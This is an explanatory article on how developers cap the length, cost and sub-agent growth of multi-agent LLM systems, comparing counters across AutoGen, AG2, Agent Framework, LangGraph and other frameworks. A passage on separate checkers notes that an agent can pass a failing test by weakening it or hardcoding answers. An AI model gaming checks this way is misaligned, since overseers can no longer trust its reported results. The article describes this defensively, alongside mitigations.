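# Limiting how long AI agents interact and how many sub-agents they create

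## Why conversations between AI agents do not end by themselves

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model only takes in text and produces text. Code around the model prepares its input, reads its output and carries out the actions it specifies, such as a web search, a command on a computer or a message to another program. Since about 2023, developers have connected agents so that one drafts and another reviews, or one splits up a large job and hands out the parts. A run stops when a model happens to produce an output that the code treats as final, or when a rule written by the developer stops it. A rule that ends a run is called a termination condition. Common ones cap the number of replies, the money or time a run may use, or the number of further agents an agent may start.

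One agent working for one person usually stops, partly because of the person, so it is easy to underrate the need for these rules.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The code first assembles a prompt, meaning all the text the model will read: standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model. The output contains a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If there is a tool call, the code runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the output contains a message and no tool call. The code then shows the message to the user and waits.

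Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first pass through the loop, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it makes an edit and reruns the tests, which all pass. The fourth output is plain text reporting the fix, which ends the loop. Nobody set the number of passes in advance. A vaguer request, such as "improve this codebase", can keep the same loop going for a long time, because there is always something left to improve and no test result shows that the work is finished.

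The code checks whether the model's output contains a tool request and, if it does, runs the model again. It does not check whether the work is finished. The final message ends one stretch of work, but the user's next message restarts the loop with the old history attached. A chat between a person and an agent ends because the person stops typing.

### Two agents facing each other

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework (a code library that runs the loops for the developer) for conversations in which a second agent takes the person's place. Its default rule is the auto-reply. When an agent receives a message from another agent, the code sends back a reply without asking a human first, unless a termination condition holds. Each reply triggers the same rule in the agent that receives it, so without a termination condition the conversation would continue indefinitely.

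Two agents set to reply to every message will keep answering each other even after one writes "thanks, that's all", which a person would usually leave unanswered. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired an agent in the role of a user, who gives instructions, with an agent in the role of an assistant, who carries them out. Some of the conversations turned into an endless exchange of thanks and goodbyes. In some cases the agents appeared to recognise that they were in a loop but still did not leave it, because a message about the loop is still a message, and the code answers it like any other. The agents' standing instructions also contribute. Li and colleagues told the assistant to end every solution with "Next request" to keep the work moving, and they had to add a special end-of-task word for the agent in the user's role to send when no work was left.

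A sensible-looking stopping rule can also fail when agents exchange courtesies. In *MARG* (2024), a system that generates reviews of scientific papers, a leader agent sends messages to worker agents, and the code treats the job as complete once the leader produces an output that sends no message. Sometimes, after the work was done, the leader thanked the workers, they replied that it was welcome, and the leader thanked them for replying. Because each thank-you was a message, the job never counted as complete.

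One fix is to mark each message to show whether it needs a reply. The framework in *Allen* (2025) marks pure notifications as "no reply required", and a dialogue ends when one agent processes a message without sending another. But the sending agent sets the mark, so the dialogue continues as long as both agents keep marking their messages as needing a reply.

A graph can represent the rules of a dialogue, with a point for each type of message and an arrow from one type to another wherever the second may follow the first. A dialogue is then a path along the arrows. If the arrows never lead back to an earlier point, the dialogue must end after at most as many messages as there are points. If they form a cycle, or if a point has an arrow to itself (a self-loop), the dialogue can go on forever. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) applies this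 analysis to a formal protocol for two agents. A restriction on the agents removes the longer cycles but leaves self-loops, so the paper also limits each of four repeating transitions to at most *k* occurrences per dialogue. Together these transitions can add no more than 4*k* steps, so the dialogue is finite whatever the agents send.

Agents that write free text have no short list of message types, and practically any message can follow any other. For example, one thank-you can follow another, which creates a cycle. A developer can't prevent these cycles by design, so they have to limit them by counting repeats, messages, seconds or money.

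A conversation between agents once had to stop when it outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read in one call. Li and colleagues listed this among the conditions that ended their chats. Current agent software works around this limit. Bolin describes how Codex replaces the history, once it passes a threshold, with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, and then continues the loop.

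### A tree that grows

A system of agents can also stay open-ended because the number of agents keeps rising. Many agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, usually to hand off part of a task. A first agent and all the sub-agents created under it, directly or indirectly, form an agent tree. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to repair a live service. It starts sub-agents to diagnose the fault and draft a patch, and these may start specialists of their own. The depth of the tree is the number of levels of sub-agents below the first agent. If every agent starts three others, the first level holds 3 sub-agents, the second 9 and the third 27, for a total of 39.

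A tree of sub-agents can keep growing even if every exchange in it stays well under a cap on replies, because each new agent may start with a fresh count. A cap on sub-agents, in turn, does not stop two agents from continuing to thank each other. Growth in a tree is also harder to notice than a long conversation, which produces one message after another in a log that somebody can read. Sub-agents can work in parallel, and in Anthropic's software a sub-agent returns only its final response to the agent that started it, so the first agent's history may show little of what happened further down the tree.

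The harm from having too many sub-agents depends on what they are allowed to do. Most of the sub-agents in Wang's example work in a disposable copy of the code, where a surplus only wastes computing. But one eventually requests access to a secret or permission to deploy the patch. Wang treats assigning work as a separate decision from granting authority, which is permission to take actions with effects outside an isolated workspace.

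### Who decides that the work is finished

A hard limit, such as a cap of ten messages or a deadline, is a termination condition that the surrounding code enforces regardless of what the models write. A model-controlled stop ends the conversation only if a model produces a certain output, such as the word APPROVE.

In Microsoft's *Termination*, a documentation page for AutoGen, a writer agent and a reviewer agent produce a haiku about the weather in Paris. The reviewer's instructions are to comment on every draft and to respond with APPROVE once the writer has dealt with the comments. The only stopping rule is a limit of three messages, which in the first run includes the user's request. The writer produces a poem, the reviewer objects that the first line has four syllables instead of five, and the run ends before the writer can respond. Microsoft then resumes the run under the same limit.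 The writer revises and the reviewer approves, but the code only counts messages, so the run continues and the writer uses the last message to send thanks and offer further help.

Another run joins the two rules with OR, so it stops at ten messages or at APPROVE, whichever comes first. This time the reviewer approves the first draft and the run ends at once. The model-controlled stop ends the run as soon as the reviewer accepts the work, and the hard limit ends it if the reviewer never does. Joining the rules with AND changes only one symbol in the code but removes this protection, because the run then needs both ten messages and an approval, and never stops if the approval never comes.

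In the first run, the reviewer miscounted the syllables in "Gentle rain whispers", which has five, and withheld approval from a poem that already met the form. Microsoft does not mention this error. When a model controls the stop, similar mistakes can delay or prevent approval over a fault that does not exist, or lead the model to approve work too early because it missed a real fault.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats loops as a normal part of how agents work and examines whether each one has an effective bound. It does not count an exit that depends on the model's output, even if the exit is explicit in the code, because the model can keep producing output that continues the loop.

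A rule checked by code is not necessarily a hard limit, either. A rule that ends the run when all the tests pass is objective and probably a better guide than the model's own opinion of its work, but it never ends the run if the tests never pass. The goal-based loops in Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) therefore have a second condition. The agent stops when a web page reaches a certain quality score or after five tries, whichever comes first.

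### What a limit costs, and what it costs to have none

A hard limit stops an agent whether or not its work is going well. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two passes would have ended the run after the agent had read the files but before it changed anything, and the user would still have paid for the reading. A cap of three would have ended the run after the agent repaired the code but before it reported what it had done. Wang raises the same worry about trees of agents, where a strict cap on how many sub-agents an agent may start can suppress useful exploration, because a wide search is valuable partly for comparing many candidates and discarding most of them.

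Without a limit, the bill grows first, and it can grow faster than the conversation. Providers usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and each call sends the model the whole history. If every call adds *m* tokens to the history, the model processes *m* tokens on the first call, 2*m* on the second, and *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 in total over *n* calls. At 200 tokens a call, that is 11,000 tokens over ten calls and about a million over a hundred. Li and colleagues capped the length of their conversations because of this quadratic growth. The growth is less severe today where the provider can reuse its computation on the unchanged beginning of a prompt. The cost of running the model then rises in proportion to length, as Bolin explains, but it still has no upper limit.

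Repeated actions do more harm than repeated reading. Hou and colleagues mention that deployed agents write files, update databases, execute code and create support tickets, and an unbounded loop can repeat any of these actions. A company can absorb a bill, but somebody has to clean up several hundred duplicate tickets, and some changes to a live system are irreversible.

These errors are not equally bad. When a limit cuts off good work, the developer sees an unfinished run and can often raise the limit and resume, as in the haiku example, although a run stopped halfway through a series of related changes may leave things worse than they were before it began. A missing limit may give no sign until something expensive has happened. That is a good reason to put a hard limit on every run, even a generous one. The developer has to supply it. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit,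 for example, warns that the kit's loop component does not itself determine when to stop.

### Systems that are meant to keep running

Some systems keep taking on new tasks indefinitely. Anthropic describes a routine that checks a feedback channel every hour for bug reports and handles any it finds. Each task ends when it meets its goal, but the routine runs until somebody turns it off. A cap on total messages would be unsuitable for this routine because it would shut down a working service on an arbitrary day.

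The developer can instead limit the work inside the routine. For each bug report, the developer can cap the number of passes through the loop and set a fixed budget of tokens, time, money or calls. The developer can also limit how many tasks start each hour. If at most 20 tasks start in an hour and the code holds each of them to $2, the routine cannot start more than $40 worth of work in an hour, however many months it runs. Each action with outside effects can require its own check, such as a person's approval before a fix goes live. Anthropic's routine runs without stopping to ask for permission, and a system like that needs fixed rules about which actions the code will carry out in place of a person's approval.

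The hourly ceiling matters because a cap on each task does not limit the total if agents can create tasks. An agent that files a bug report about its own fix, for example, gives the routine a new task, with a new allowance, for the following hour.

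## Counting replies, turns and rounds

The simplest hard limit stops the run when a count reaches a fixed number. Frameworks count different things, sometimes under the same name. With a cap of 3, two agents may exchange three messages or eight, depending on which setting the developer used.

Most of the variants appear in the AutoGen family. AutoGen 0.2 is the older version of Microsoft's framework, and AG2 is a fork, or copy, of it that a separate group of developers now maintains. Both have the same counters. Microsoft later rewrote AutoGen, and developers build conversations in the new version with a component named AgentChat. AutoGen's successor is Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that the framework's group chat was stable in both languages it supports, Python and .NET.

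### Turns, automatic replies and rounds

In AutoGen 0.2 and AG2, a developer starts a two-agent chat by calling `initiate_chat`, which accepts an optional `max_turns` value. A turn consists of one message from each agent, and the opening message counts as part of the first turn. In the trace in AG2's *Ending a chat*, `max_turns=2` means that agent A opens, B replies, A replies, B replies, and the chat ends. Each turn is one pass through a loop that sends a message from A and collects B's reply. Before every pass after the first, the code checks whether another termination condition already holds. `max_turns` has no default value, so the number of turns is unlimited unless the developer sets it or another condition ends the chat.

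Each agent also has its own cap on auto-replies, `max_consecutive_auto_reply`. The code checks the cap when the agent is next due to reply, so the other agent sends one more message after the cap is reached. In AG2, with a cap of 2 on agent A, A opens, agent B replies, A sends its first auto-reply, B replies, A sends its second, B replies, and A stops. Agent A has sent three messages because the opening message is not an auto-reply.

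An auto-reply counts toward the cap even if no model wrote it, because AG2's code checks the cap before it runs a tool, executes code or calls the model. In a common arrangement, one agent writes code and a second runs it and sends back the result, so each execution uses up one of the second agent's replies.

The default cap of 100 is loose. If two of AG2's standard assistant agents, which never ask a human for input, chat and nothing else stops them, the chat ends after 201 messages, made up of the opening message and 100 replies from each agent. The agent that did not open the chat reaches its cap first.

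A group chat has a manager that picks the next speaker, and `max_round` limits the total number of messages. The opening message again counts as the first round. With three agents taking turns and `max_round=5`, the speakers are A, B, C, A and B, and the chat ends after the fifth message. The default is 10. The manager is also an agent with its own auto-reply cap, but AG2 sets that cap to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 by default, the largest value a signed 64-bit integer can hold. In practice a chat never reaches that cap, so `max_round` has to limit its length.

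### When the cap asks a person

In AutoGen 0.2 and AG2, whether a chat ends at the auto-reply cap depends on the agent's `human_input_mode`. In NEVER mode, the chat ends at the cap. In TERMINATE mode, a person decides what to do. In ALWAYS mode, the code prompts a person at every message, and according to AG2 the cap then has no effect. The default is TERMINATE for the basic agent type, `ConversableAgent`, NEVER for the assistant type, and ALWAYS for AG2's `UserProxyAgent`, which stands in for the user.

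In TERMINATE mode, what the person types at the cap determines how many more automatic replies the agent can send. Typing "exit" ends the chat. Pressing Enter lets the agent send one more automatic reply, and because the counter stays at or above the cap, the code prompts the person again at the next message. Typing anything else sends that text as the agent's reply and resets the counter to zero. Under a cap of 100, typing "continue" therefore approves another hundred automatic replies, while pressing Enter approves one, although the two probably feel much the same to the person.

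A run on a server may have nobody to answer the prompt. An auto-reply cap is a hard limit only in NEVER mode, so a developer who wants a hard limit should set that mode explicitly instead of relying on the agent's type.

An agent counts its consecutive automatic replies separately for each sender, so an agent with a cap of 3 that talks to five others can send 15 automatic replies. "Consecutive" means without a human reply in between. Messages to other agents do not interrupt the count, but starting a new chat with the same partner resets it.

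### Caps in AgentChat

In AgentChat, a developer attaches termination conditions to a team of agents. One condition, `MaxMessageTermination`, stops the run after a given number of messages. The user's request counts, so a cap of 3 leaves two messages for the agents. Tool calls and their results don't count by default. According to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, the developer can include them with the `include_agent_event` option. Without it, an agent that calls 20 tools before it replies uses one message.

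Even with that option on, an agent can exceed the cap. One response can contain many tool calls, and Microsoft explains that a team checks its termination condition only after the whole response is complete. If the cap is 10, including tool calls, an agent can still make 30 calls in one response before the team checks the count. The same delay affects every other termination condition on the team, including one on elapsed time.

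The count also resets after each run. When Microsoft resumed the haiku team from the previous section, the agents could send three more messages, so the conversation reached six messages under a cap of three. This is harmless when a person reads the result and decides whether to continue. But developers often write a program that resumes the team until the reviewer approves. Without its own counter, such a program can keep resuming the team indefinitely, because the cap limits only the length of each run.

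AgentChat also has a `max_turns` setting, but there a turn is one participant's reply rather than a round trip. If a developer moves a two-agent chat from AutoGen 0.2 to AgentChat and keeps `max_turns=10`, the chat's maximum length is halved. An AgentChat team keeps this count separately from its termination conditions. If a program saves the team's state and loads it later, it also restores the turn count.

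In AgentChat, neither `max_turns` nor the termination condition has a default. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._round_robin_group_chat* warns that a group chat without a termination condition will run indefinitely. Forgetting to set a limit is therefore worse in AgentChat than in the older version, where the auto-reply cap of 100 would eventually end the chat or bring in a person.

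### Caps in Microsoft Agent Framework

In the .NET version of Agent Framework, the `MaximumIterationCount` setting limits the number of agent turns. Microsoft sets it to 5 in an example where a copywriter and a reviewer work on a slogan for an electric car. The sample conversation has five agent messages, so the user's request does not count. The reviewer approves the slogan in the fourth message, and in the fifth the copywriter only says thanks and repeats the slogan.

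Microsoft's Python examples use a function that checks the conversation to determine whether to stop. One example stops the chat when the conversation contains four messages, and another stops it when the agents have produced four. The user's request counts towards the limit only in the first example, which therefore allows one fewer agent message.

Another example has no cap and no stopping function. Its code for choosing the next speaker picks the researcher until the researcher writes "I have finished", then the writer, then the researcher again, so nothing in the example ends the chat. The example is meant to illustrate speaker selection, but developers do copy examples into their own code.

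Customising the framework can disable a cap that the developer has set. In the Python version, a developer can replace the orchestrator, the component that chooses speakers. The framework then ignores the `max_rounds` value and the termination condition set in the usual place, so the developer has to set both on the new orchestrator. Microsoft also gives a .NET example of a custom manager that sets a cap of 10 and replaces the inherited stopping check with a search for the word "approve", without calling the inherited check. Running the example with a reviewer that never approves would show whether the chat still stops after ten turns.

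### What a setting of 3 allows

The table below applies a limit of 3 to each counter in a chat between agents A and B. U stands for a user's request. In the AutoGen 0.2 and AG2 rows, A sends the opening message itself and neither agent asks a human for input.

| Setting | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| `max_round=3` (AutoGen 0.2, AG2) | A B A | 3 |
| `MaxMessageTermination(3)` (AgentChat) | U A B | 3 |
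| `max_turns=3` (AgentChat) | U A B A | 4 |
| `MaximumIterationCount=3` (Agent Framework) | U A B A | 4 |
| `max_turns=3` (AutoGen 0.2, AG2) | A B A B A B | 6 |
| auto-reply cap of 3 on B (AutoGen 0.2, AG2) | A B A B A B A | 7 |
| auto-reply cap of 3 on A (AutoGen 0.2, AG2) | A B A B A B A B | 8 |

The traces above give the total number of messages for a setting of *k*. In AutoGen 0.2, `max_turns` allows *k* round trips of two messages, for a total of 2*k*. An auto-reply cap on A, the agent that opens, gives 2*k* + 2 messages, because A sends the opening message and *k* automatic replies, and B answers each of them. A cap on B gives 2*k* + 1, because B replies *k* times and A sends one more message before B stops. The conversations printed in Microsoft's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* match these formulas. Two comedian agents exchange six messages under `max_turns=3`, and four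 when the agent that opens has an auto-reply cap of 1.

The settings also determine which agent sends the last message. Suppose one agent writes and another reviews. With any value of `max_turns` in AutoGen 0.2, the chat ends on a review that the writer cannot act on. With `MaxMessageTermination`, an odd cap ends on a review and an even cap ends on a draft. Microsoft uses a cap of 4 for one full cycle of review and revision, which covers the request, the draft, the review and the revised draft.

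### What the program gets back at the cap

When a chat in AG2 reaches `max_turns`, the function returns a normal result with the history, the cost and a summary, which by default is the last message. The code emits a separate event with the reason for stopping, but a program that reads only the summary may treat a half-finished draft as the answer. AG2 can also run chats in sequence and pass earlier summaries to later chats, so the last message of a truncated chat can enter the next one as if it were a conclusion. AgentChat includes the reason in the result itself, for example "Maximum number of messages 3 reached", and the developer's program should check it before using the output.

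Other frameworks raise an error instead. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, represents an agent program as a graph whose nodes each run code or call a model. Its `recursion_limit` caps the number of steps in a run, and a run that uses them all up gets the error described in LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives the example of a program with two nodes that each lead to the other, which runs until it gets this error.

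LangGraph's recursion limit counts steps, not messages. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked on LangChain's forum how 77 messages could fit under a limit of 50. Another user answered that one model call takes one step, and so does one round of tool use, even if the model requests many tools at once and they run in parallel. A limit of 50 steps thus allows about 25 model calls with 25 rounds of tool use between them, and does not limit the number of tools in each round.

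The error does not return the run's intermediate state to the caller, as nirgi observed. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a way around this, which the developer has to build in beforehand: the graph tracks its remaining steps and returns what it has before they run out. Raising the limit is quicker, and LangChain's examples show a value of 1,000. LangChain also advises developers who did not expect many iterations to check for a cycle first. If there is one, a higher limit only makes the run take longer to fail.

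OpenAI's Agents SDK counts passes through the agent loop. Each pass consists of a model call and any tools it requests. A handoff, where one agent transfers the conversation to another, leads to another pass in the same run. When a run exceeds `max_turns`, the SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error. A developer who posted *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* on OpenAI's forum said the agent seemed to have completed some of the work, but the developer could not retrieve the last tool result. Another attempt produced the same error. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a handler that returns a prepared answer instead of the error, such as a message that the agent could not finish within the limit.

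CrewAI is a framework for teams of agents with assigned roles. When an agent reaches `max_iter`, CrewAI forces a final answer by telling the model to give its best answer now. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can limit the number of model calls in a run, and it raises an error if the run exceeds that limit. It can also limit how many times its loop component repeats. When the loop stops at this limit, the work done so far remains available.

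Defaults change between releases. The table's defaults for CrewAI and ADK come from 2025 releases. The OpenAI figure is for version 0.6.0 and comes from Tessl, a site that hosts descriptions of software libraries. The LangGraph figure comes from a Machine Learning Plus tutorial, and newer releases may use a higher default.

| Framework and setting | What it counts | Default | At the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
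| LangGraph, `recursion_limit` | steps, each of which may run several nodes in parallel | 25 | raises an error; returns partial work only if the developer has prepared for it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_turns` | model calls, each with its tools | 10 | raises an error, or returns an answer the developer prepared |
| CrewAI, `max_iter` | one agent's passes through its loop on a task | 20 or 25, depending on the release | forces a final answer |
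| Google ADK, `max_llm_calls` | model calls in a run | 500 | raises an error |
| Google ADK loop component, `max_iterations` | repetitions of the loop | none | stops and keeps the work done so far |

An error is the safest of these outcomes for a program that acts on the result, because nobody can mistake it for success. A person waiting for a research summary would usually prefer clearly labeled partial work. A forced answer is the hardest to judge, since a model that has read half the relevant files may write a conclusion that looks like one based on all of them. In any framework, setting the limit explicitly is better than relying on a default that an update can change.

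### Caps inside caps

Each of these caps applies to one level of a system, and the caps multiply across levels, so modest caps can together allow many model calls. For example, if a group chat may run for 10 rounds, and the speaker in each round may take up to 10 tool steps before replying, with one model call per step, the chat can make up to 10 × 10 = 100 model calls.

A third level can arise without anyone planning it, because a tool can itself be an agent. In an example on AutoGen's introductory page, Microsoft caps an assistant at 10 tool iterations and gives it two agents as tools, a mathematics expert and a chemistry expert. Suppose the assistant consults one expert on every step, and each expert may also make 10 model calls per consultation. One reply could then take 10 calls by the assistant and 100 by the experts, which comes to 1,100 calls over 10 rounds. If the assistant consulted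 both experts on every step, the total would be 2,100.

The outer counter may show little of the activity in nested chats. AG2 lets an agent produce a reply by holding a whole conversation with other agents, and the outer chat counts the result as one automatic reply. If an agent may send 10 automatic replies and each one triggers an inner chat with `max_turns=5`, the inner chats can contain 100 messages in total, but the outer counter reaches only 10. Choosing speakers can also add model calls. In Agent Framework, the orchestrator may be an agent with its own model and tools, in which case it makes at least one model call each time it chooses a speaker.

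A cap on an inner level does not limit the total unless the outer level has one too. Microsoft's source code for AgentChat includes an example in which a writer and a reviewer form an inner team with a cap of four messages, and a person can comment each time the inner team finishes. The inner team gets another four messages on every pass. The outer team stops only when the person types "exit", so the writer and reviewer continue for as long as the person keeps pressing Enter to skip the comment.

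A developer can find the worst case by listing every loop in the system with its cap and multiplying the caps of nested loops. If any loop has no cap, the worst case is unbounded. Lowering one cap from 10 to 5 roughly halves the total, but also restricts agents that had a good reason to use all ten steps. If every level instead adds its model calls to a single counter for the whole run, a cap on that counter limits the total directly and leaves the agents free to divide it up. A budget of tokens or money works the same way.

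### How cost grows with length

Each call sends the model the history so far, so the total input grows with the square of the number of calls, as the previous section showed. The opening message doesn't need a call, so a conversation of *n* messages with *t* tokens each uses *t* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens.

With messages of 500 tokens, a conversation of 10 messages uses 22,500 input tokens. One of 100 messages uses 2,475,000, or 110 times as many for 10 times the messages. At an illustrative price of $2 per million input tokens, the shorter conversation costs less than 5 cents and the longer one almost $5. Two AG2 assistants that reach the default auto-reply cap after 201 messages would use about 10 million input tokens. Output grows only in proportion to the number of replies, from 4,500 tokens for 10 messages to 49,500 for 100.

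The haiku example shows the same pattern on a small scale. Over five model calls, the input grew from 30 tokens to 70, 181, 234 and 279. The agents read 794 tokens in total and wrote 264. The formula leaves out standing instructions, lists of tools and tool results, all of which add to the input.

Resetting a counter leaves the conversation history in place. Later on the same page, Microsoft puts the two haiku agents into a new team and repeats the same request. The first call takes 467 input tokens instead of 30, most likely because the agents still hold the earlier conversations. When Microsoft creates new agents for a later example, the first call takes 30 again. A program that keeps resuming the same agents therefore uses more input tokens on each run, even if every run stays within its cap.

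In Agent Framework, every agent in a group chat sees the full history, so adding an agent increases input tokens proportionally more than it increases messages. If two agents take 10 turns each, at 500 tokens a message, they produce 20 messages and read 95,000 tokens. A third agent that also takes 10 turns increases the messages by half, to 30, and more than doubles the input, to 217,500 tokens.

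Splitting a long conversation helps for the same reason. Ten separate conversations of 10 messages use 225,000 input tokens, about a tenth of what a single conversation of 100 messages uses. This saving assumes that the task divides into independent parts. Otherwise, each new conversation has to start with a summary of the earlier ones, which adds tokens and may leave out something that a later part needs.

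A developer can also shorten what the model reads on each call. An example filter from OpenAI keeps the standing instructions and only the last five items of the history. With messages of 500 tokens, a conversation of 100 messages would then use 242,500 input tokens instead of 2,475,000, and each further message would add a constant 2,500. However, the filter also removes the user's original request once five newer items have followed it, and the agent then continues without the text of the task. Keeping the request in every prompt avoids this and adds only the request's own length to each call.

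## Stopping on content, on lack of progress or on a budget

A message limit stops a run regardless of what the agents have achieved. Other termination conditions, only some of which are hard limits, depend on what the agents write, whether the work is improving, or how much the run has cost.

### Keywords and approval calls

The simplest condition on content is a keyword. AgentChat's `TextMentionTermination` stops the run when a chosen text appears in a message. The check takes almost no compute, and it can end the run as soon as a reviewer is satisfied. But it depends on the model's wording, and the code ignores what the text means. If the keyword is "APPROVE", the run ends when the reviewer writes "I can't APPROVE this yet" and continues when the reviewer accepts the work with "Looks good to me". Matching the keyword only in the reviewer's messages, and only on a line of its own, removes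 most false matches, but the run still continues if the reviewer accepts the work without writing the keyword.

A dedicated tool call is less ambiguous because it is a separate part of the model's output, so a sentence about approval cannot trigger it. The model still controls when the run stops. In an example from Microsoft, the run ends when the reviewer calls a tool named `approve`. The reviewer praises the writer's first haiku but suggests mentioning the Seine, then calls the tool without further comment after the writer does so.

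The `approve` function in this example is empty and returns nothing, so the last message of the run is the word "None", and a program that takes the last message as the answer gets that instead of a poem. The condition also checks only the name of the function that ran. If a developer made `approve` run tests and return an error when they fail, a failed approval would still end the run, so the condition needs to check the function's result as well.

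### A separate checker

A checker tests the work itself instead of relying on an agent's statement about it. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks checks on a five-level ladder:

1. a deterministic test, such as whether a command exits without an error
2. a rule about the text, such as a required format
3. evidence from real use, which may arrive late
4. another model's score against a rubric
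5. a person's approval

Macedo classified 50 loops from a public catalogue by hand. Half relied mainly on a deterministic test, a fifth on a rule, and 22% on a model's score. These figures come from one person's reading of one catalogue, but they suggest that developers who publish their loops prefer checks that a model cannot pass by persuasion.

The developer controls a deterministic check only if the agent can't change it. An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test, if it can edit the test files, or by writing the expected answer directly into the program. To prevent this, the developer can keep the tests outside the folder the agent may edit and run a final check on cases the agent never worked with. Macedo also recommends confirming that a test fails before the fix and passes after it, since a test that has never failed may pass even when the code is wrong.

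A model used as a checker also makes mistakes. When the same model writes and grades, the grade can rise without the quality improving, so Macedo recommends a different model as judge. But when *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three judge models the same final responses and correct answers, they attributed the failures to different causes. A judge can also pass a failed run because the correct answer appears somewhere in the run's record. Agreement among the working agents is no more reliable as a test of success. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists premature consensus and ignored corrections among the causes of failure.

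Checking after every round also gives a bad result many chances to pass. If a judge wrongly accepts a bad draft with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in *n* rounds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 5% and 20 rounds, that is 64%. Requiring two acceptances in a row reduces it to about 4%. The reduction is smaller if the judge consistently misses certain flaws, because it will then accept the same flaw twice.

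### Detecting a lack of progress

A run that cannot pass its success test may still have most of its message cap left. A no-progress test can stop it before it reaches the cap. The surrounding code controls most of these tests, but the agents' behaviour determines whether they stop the run.

The test that takes the least compute compares the agent's actions. After each tool call, the code stores a fingerprint of the tool's name, arguments and result, and counts repeats among the last ten or so. Comparing only with the previous call would miss an agent that alternates between two files. The fingerprint has to include the result, because an agent that reruns the tests after every edit makes the same call each time but gets new information. An agent waiting for a slow job may get "still running" 20 times without being stuck, so the developer has to exempt such calls. If results contain a timestamp,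 every fingerprint is unique and the test finds no repeats.

Exact comparison misses repetition in ordinary conversation. Suppose one agent writes "A missing file should raise an error", another replies "Agreed, the function ought to fail if the file is absent", and the first answers "Yes, carrying on silently would be wrong." No two messages match, but the agents are no longer making progress. Code can compare meanings by converting each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. This may catch the rewording, but it may also flag real work, such as two reports of similar fixes in neighbouring lines. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that existing embedding models do not capture the structure of agents' reasoning well.

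If the agents edit files, the code can ignore the conversation and take a fingerprint of the project folder after each round. If a fingerprint matches an earlier one, the agents have probably gone in a circle, for example because one keeps adding a line that the other removes. The test misses such loops if an agent also appends a line to a log every round, because the fingerprint then never repeats. It can also stop an agent too early if the agent needs to read for several rounds before its first edit.

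When agents are revising a document, the code can measure how much each draft differs from the previous one and stop them once the changes stay small, for example below 2% of the words for two rounds in a row. Two agents that keep replacing each other's introduction will never trigger this rule, because every change is large. The rule can also stop agents too early, since correcting one wrong digit may be the most important change in the document.

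Waiting for changes to stop is more reliable when there are only a few possible states. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds the cause of faults in networks of computer services. A model labels each service as healthy, the origin of the fault or a symptom of it. When a label changes, the code puts the neighbouring services back on the list to examine, because their labels may depend on it. The investigation ends when the list is empty or the step budget runs out. Two neighbours' labels could keep changing in response to each other, so the code counts each service's label changes and, past a threshold, sets the label to "defer", meaning the evidence is inconclusive.

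In Jha and colleagues' design, each label comes with a summary of the evidence. A developer who copies the method should compare only the labels. If the code also compared the summaries, a reworded summary would count as a change and trigger another examination of the neighbours.

A numerical score is better still, if the task has one. Suppose 30 tests fail at the start, and the code stops the run after two consecutive rounds without a new best number of passing tests. Each new best takes at most two rounds and fixes at least one test, so the run ends within 60 rounds. With *N* failing tests and a stop after *m* rounds without a new best, the hard limit is *m* × *N* rounds, provided that the set of tests stays fixed. Comparing each round with the previous one instead of the best would remove this limit, because a run that alternates between 20 and 21 passing tests improves every other round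 and would never trigger the stop.

Open-ended tasks rarely have such a score. Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft, uses a model to judge progress. The orchestrator, which directs the other agents, regularly answers questions such as whether the team is repeating itself and making progress. In the AgentChat version, an unfavourable answer adds one to a stall counter, and a favourable answer subtracts one unless the counter is at zero. When the counter reaches a threshold, the orchestrator updates its list of facts, writes a new plan and restarts the work. Replanning suits a team that has chosen a bad approach but could find a better one.

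The stall counter can also fail to stop an unproductive run. If the orchestrator's answers alternate between unfavourable and favourable, the counter moves between 0 and 1 and never reaches a threshold of 3. The orchestrator may count rewordings of the same point as progress. Because replanning resets the counter, a team can stall, replan and stall again. A developer therefore needs a cap on the number of new plans or a hard limit on the whole run.

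### Token, time and money budgets

The code surrounding the agents controls the budget, so a budget is a hard limit if that code enforces it properly. A budget can stop a run with few but very long messages, which a message cap would allow, but it limits useful work and waste alike.

The code should check the budget before each call. AgentChat's `TokenUsageTermination` adds up the tokens that the agents report, and the team checks the total after each response, when the run has already used them. Tokens that an agent doesn't report never count. Before a call, the code knows the amount spent so far, *S*, and can count the input tokens, *i*. If the developer has set a maximum output length, *o*, the code can allow the call only if

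*S* + *p*<sub>in</sub> · *i* + *p*<sub>out</sub> · *o* ≤ *B*

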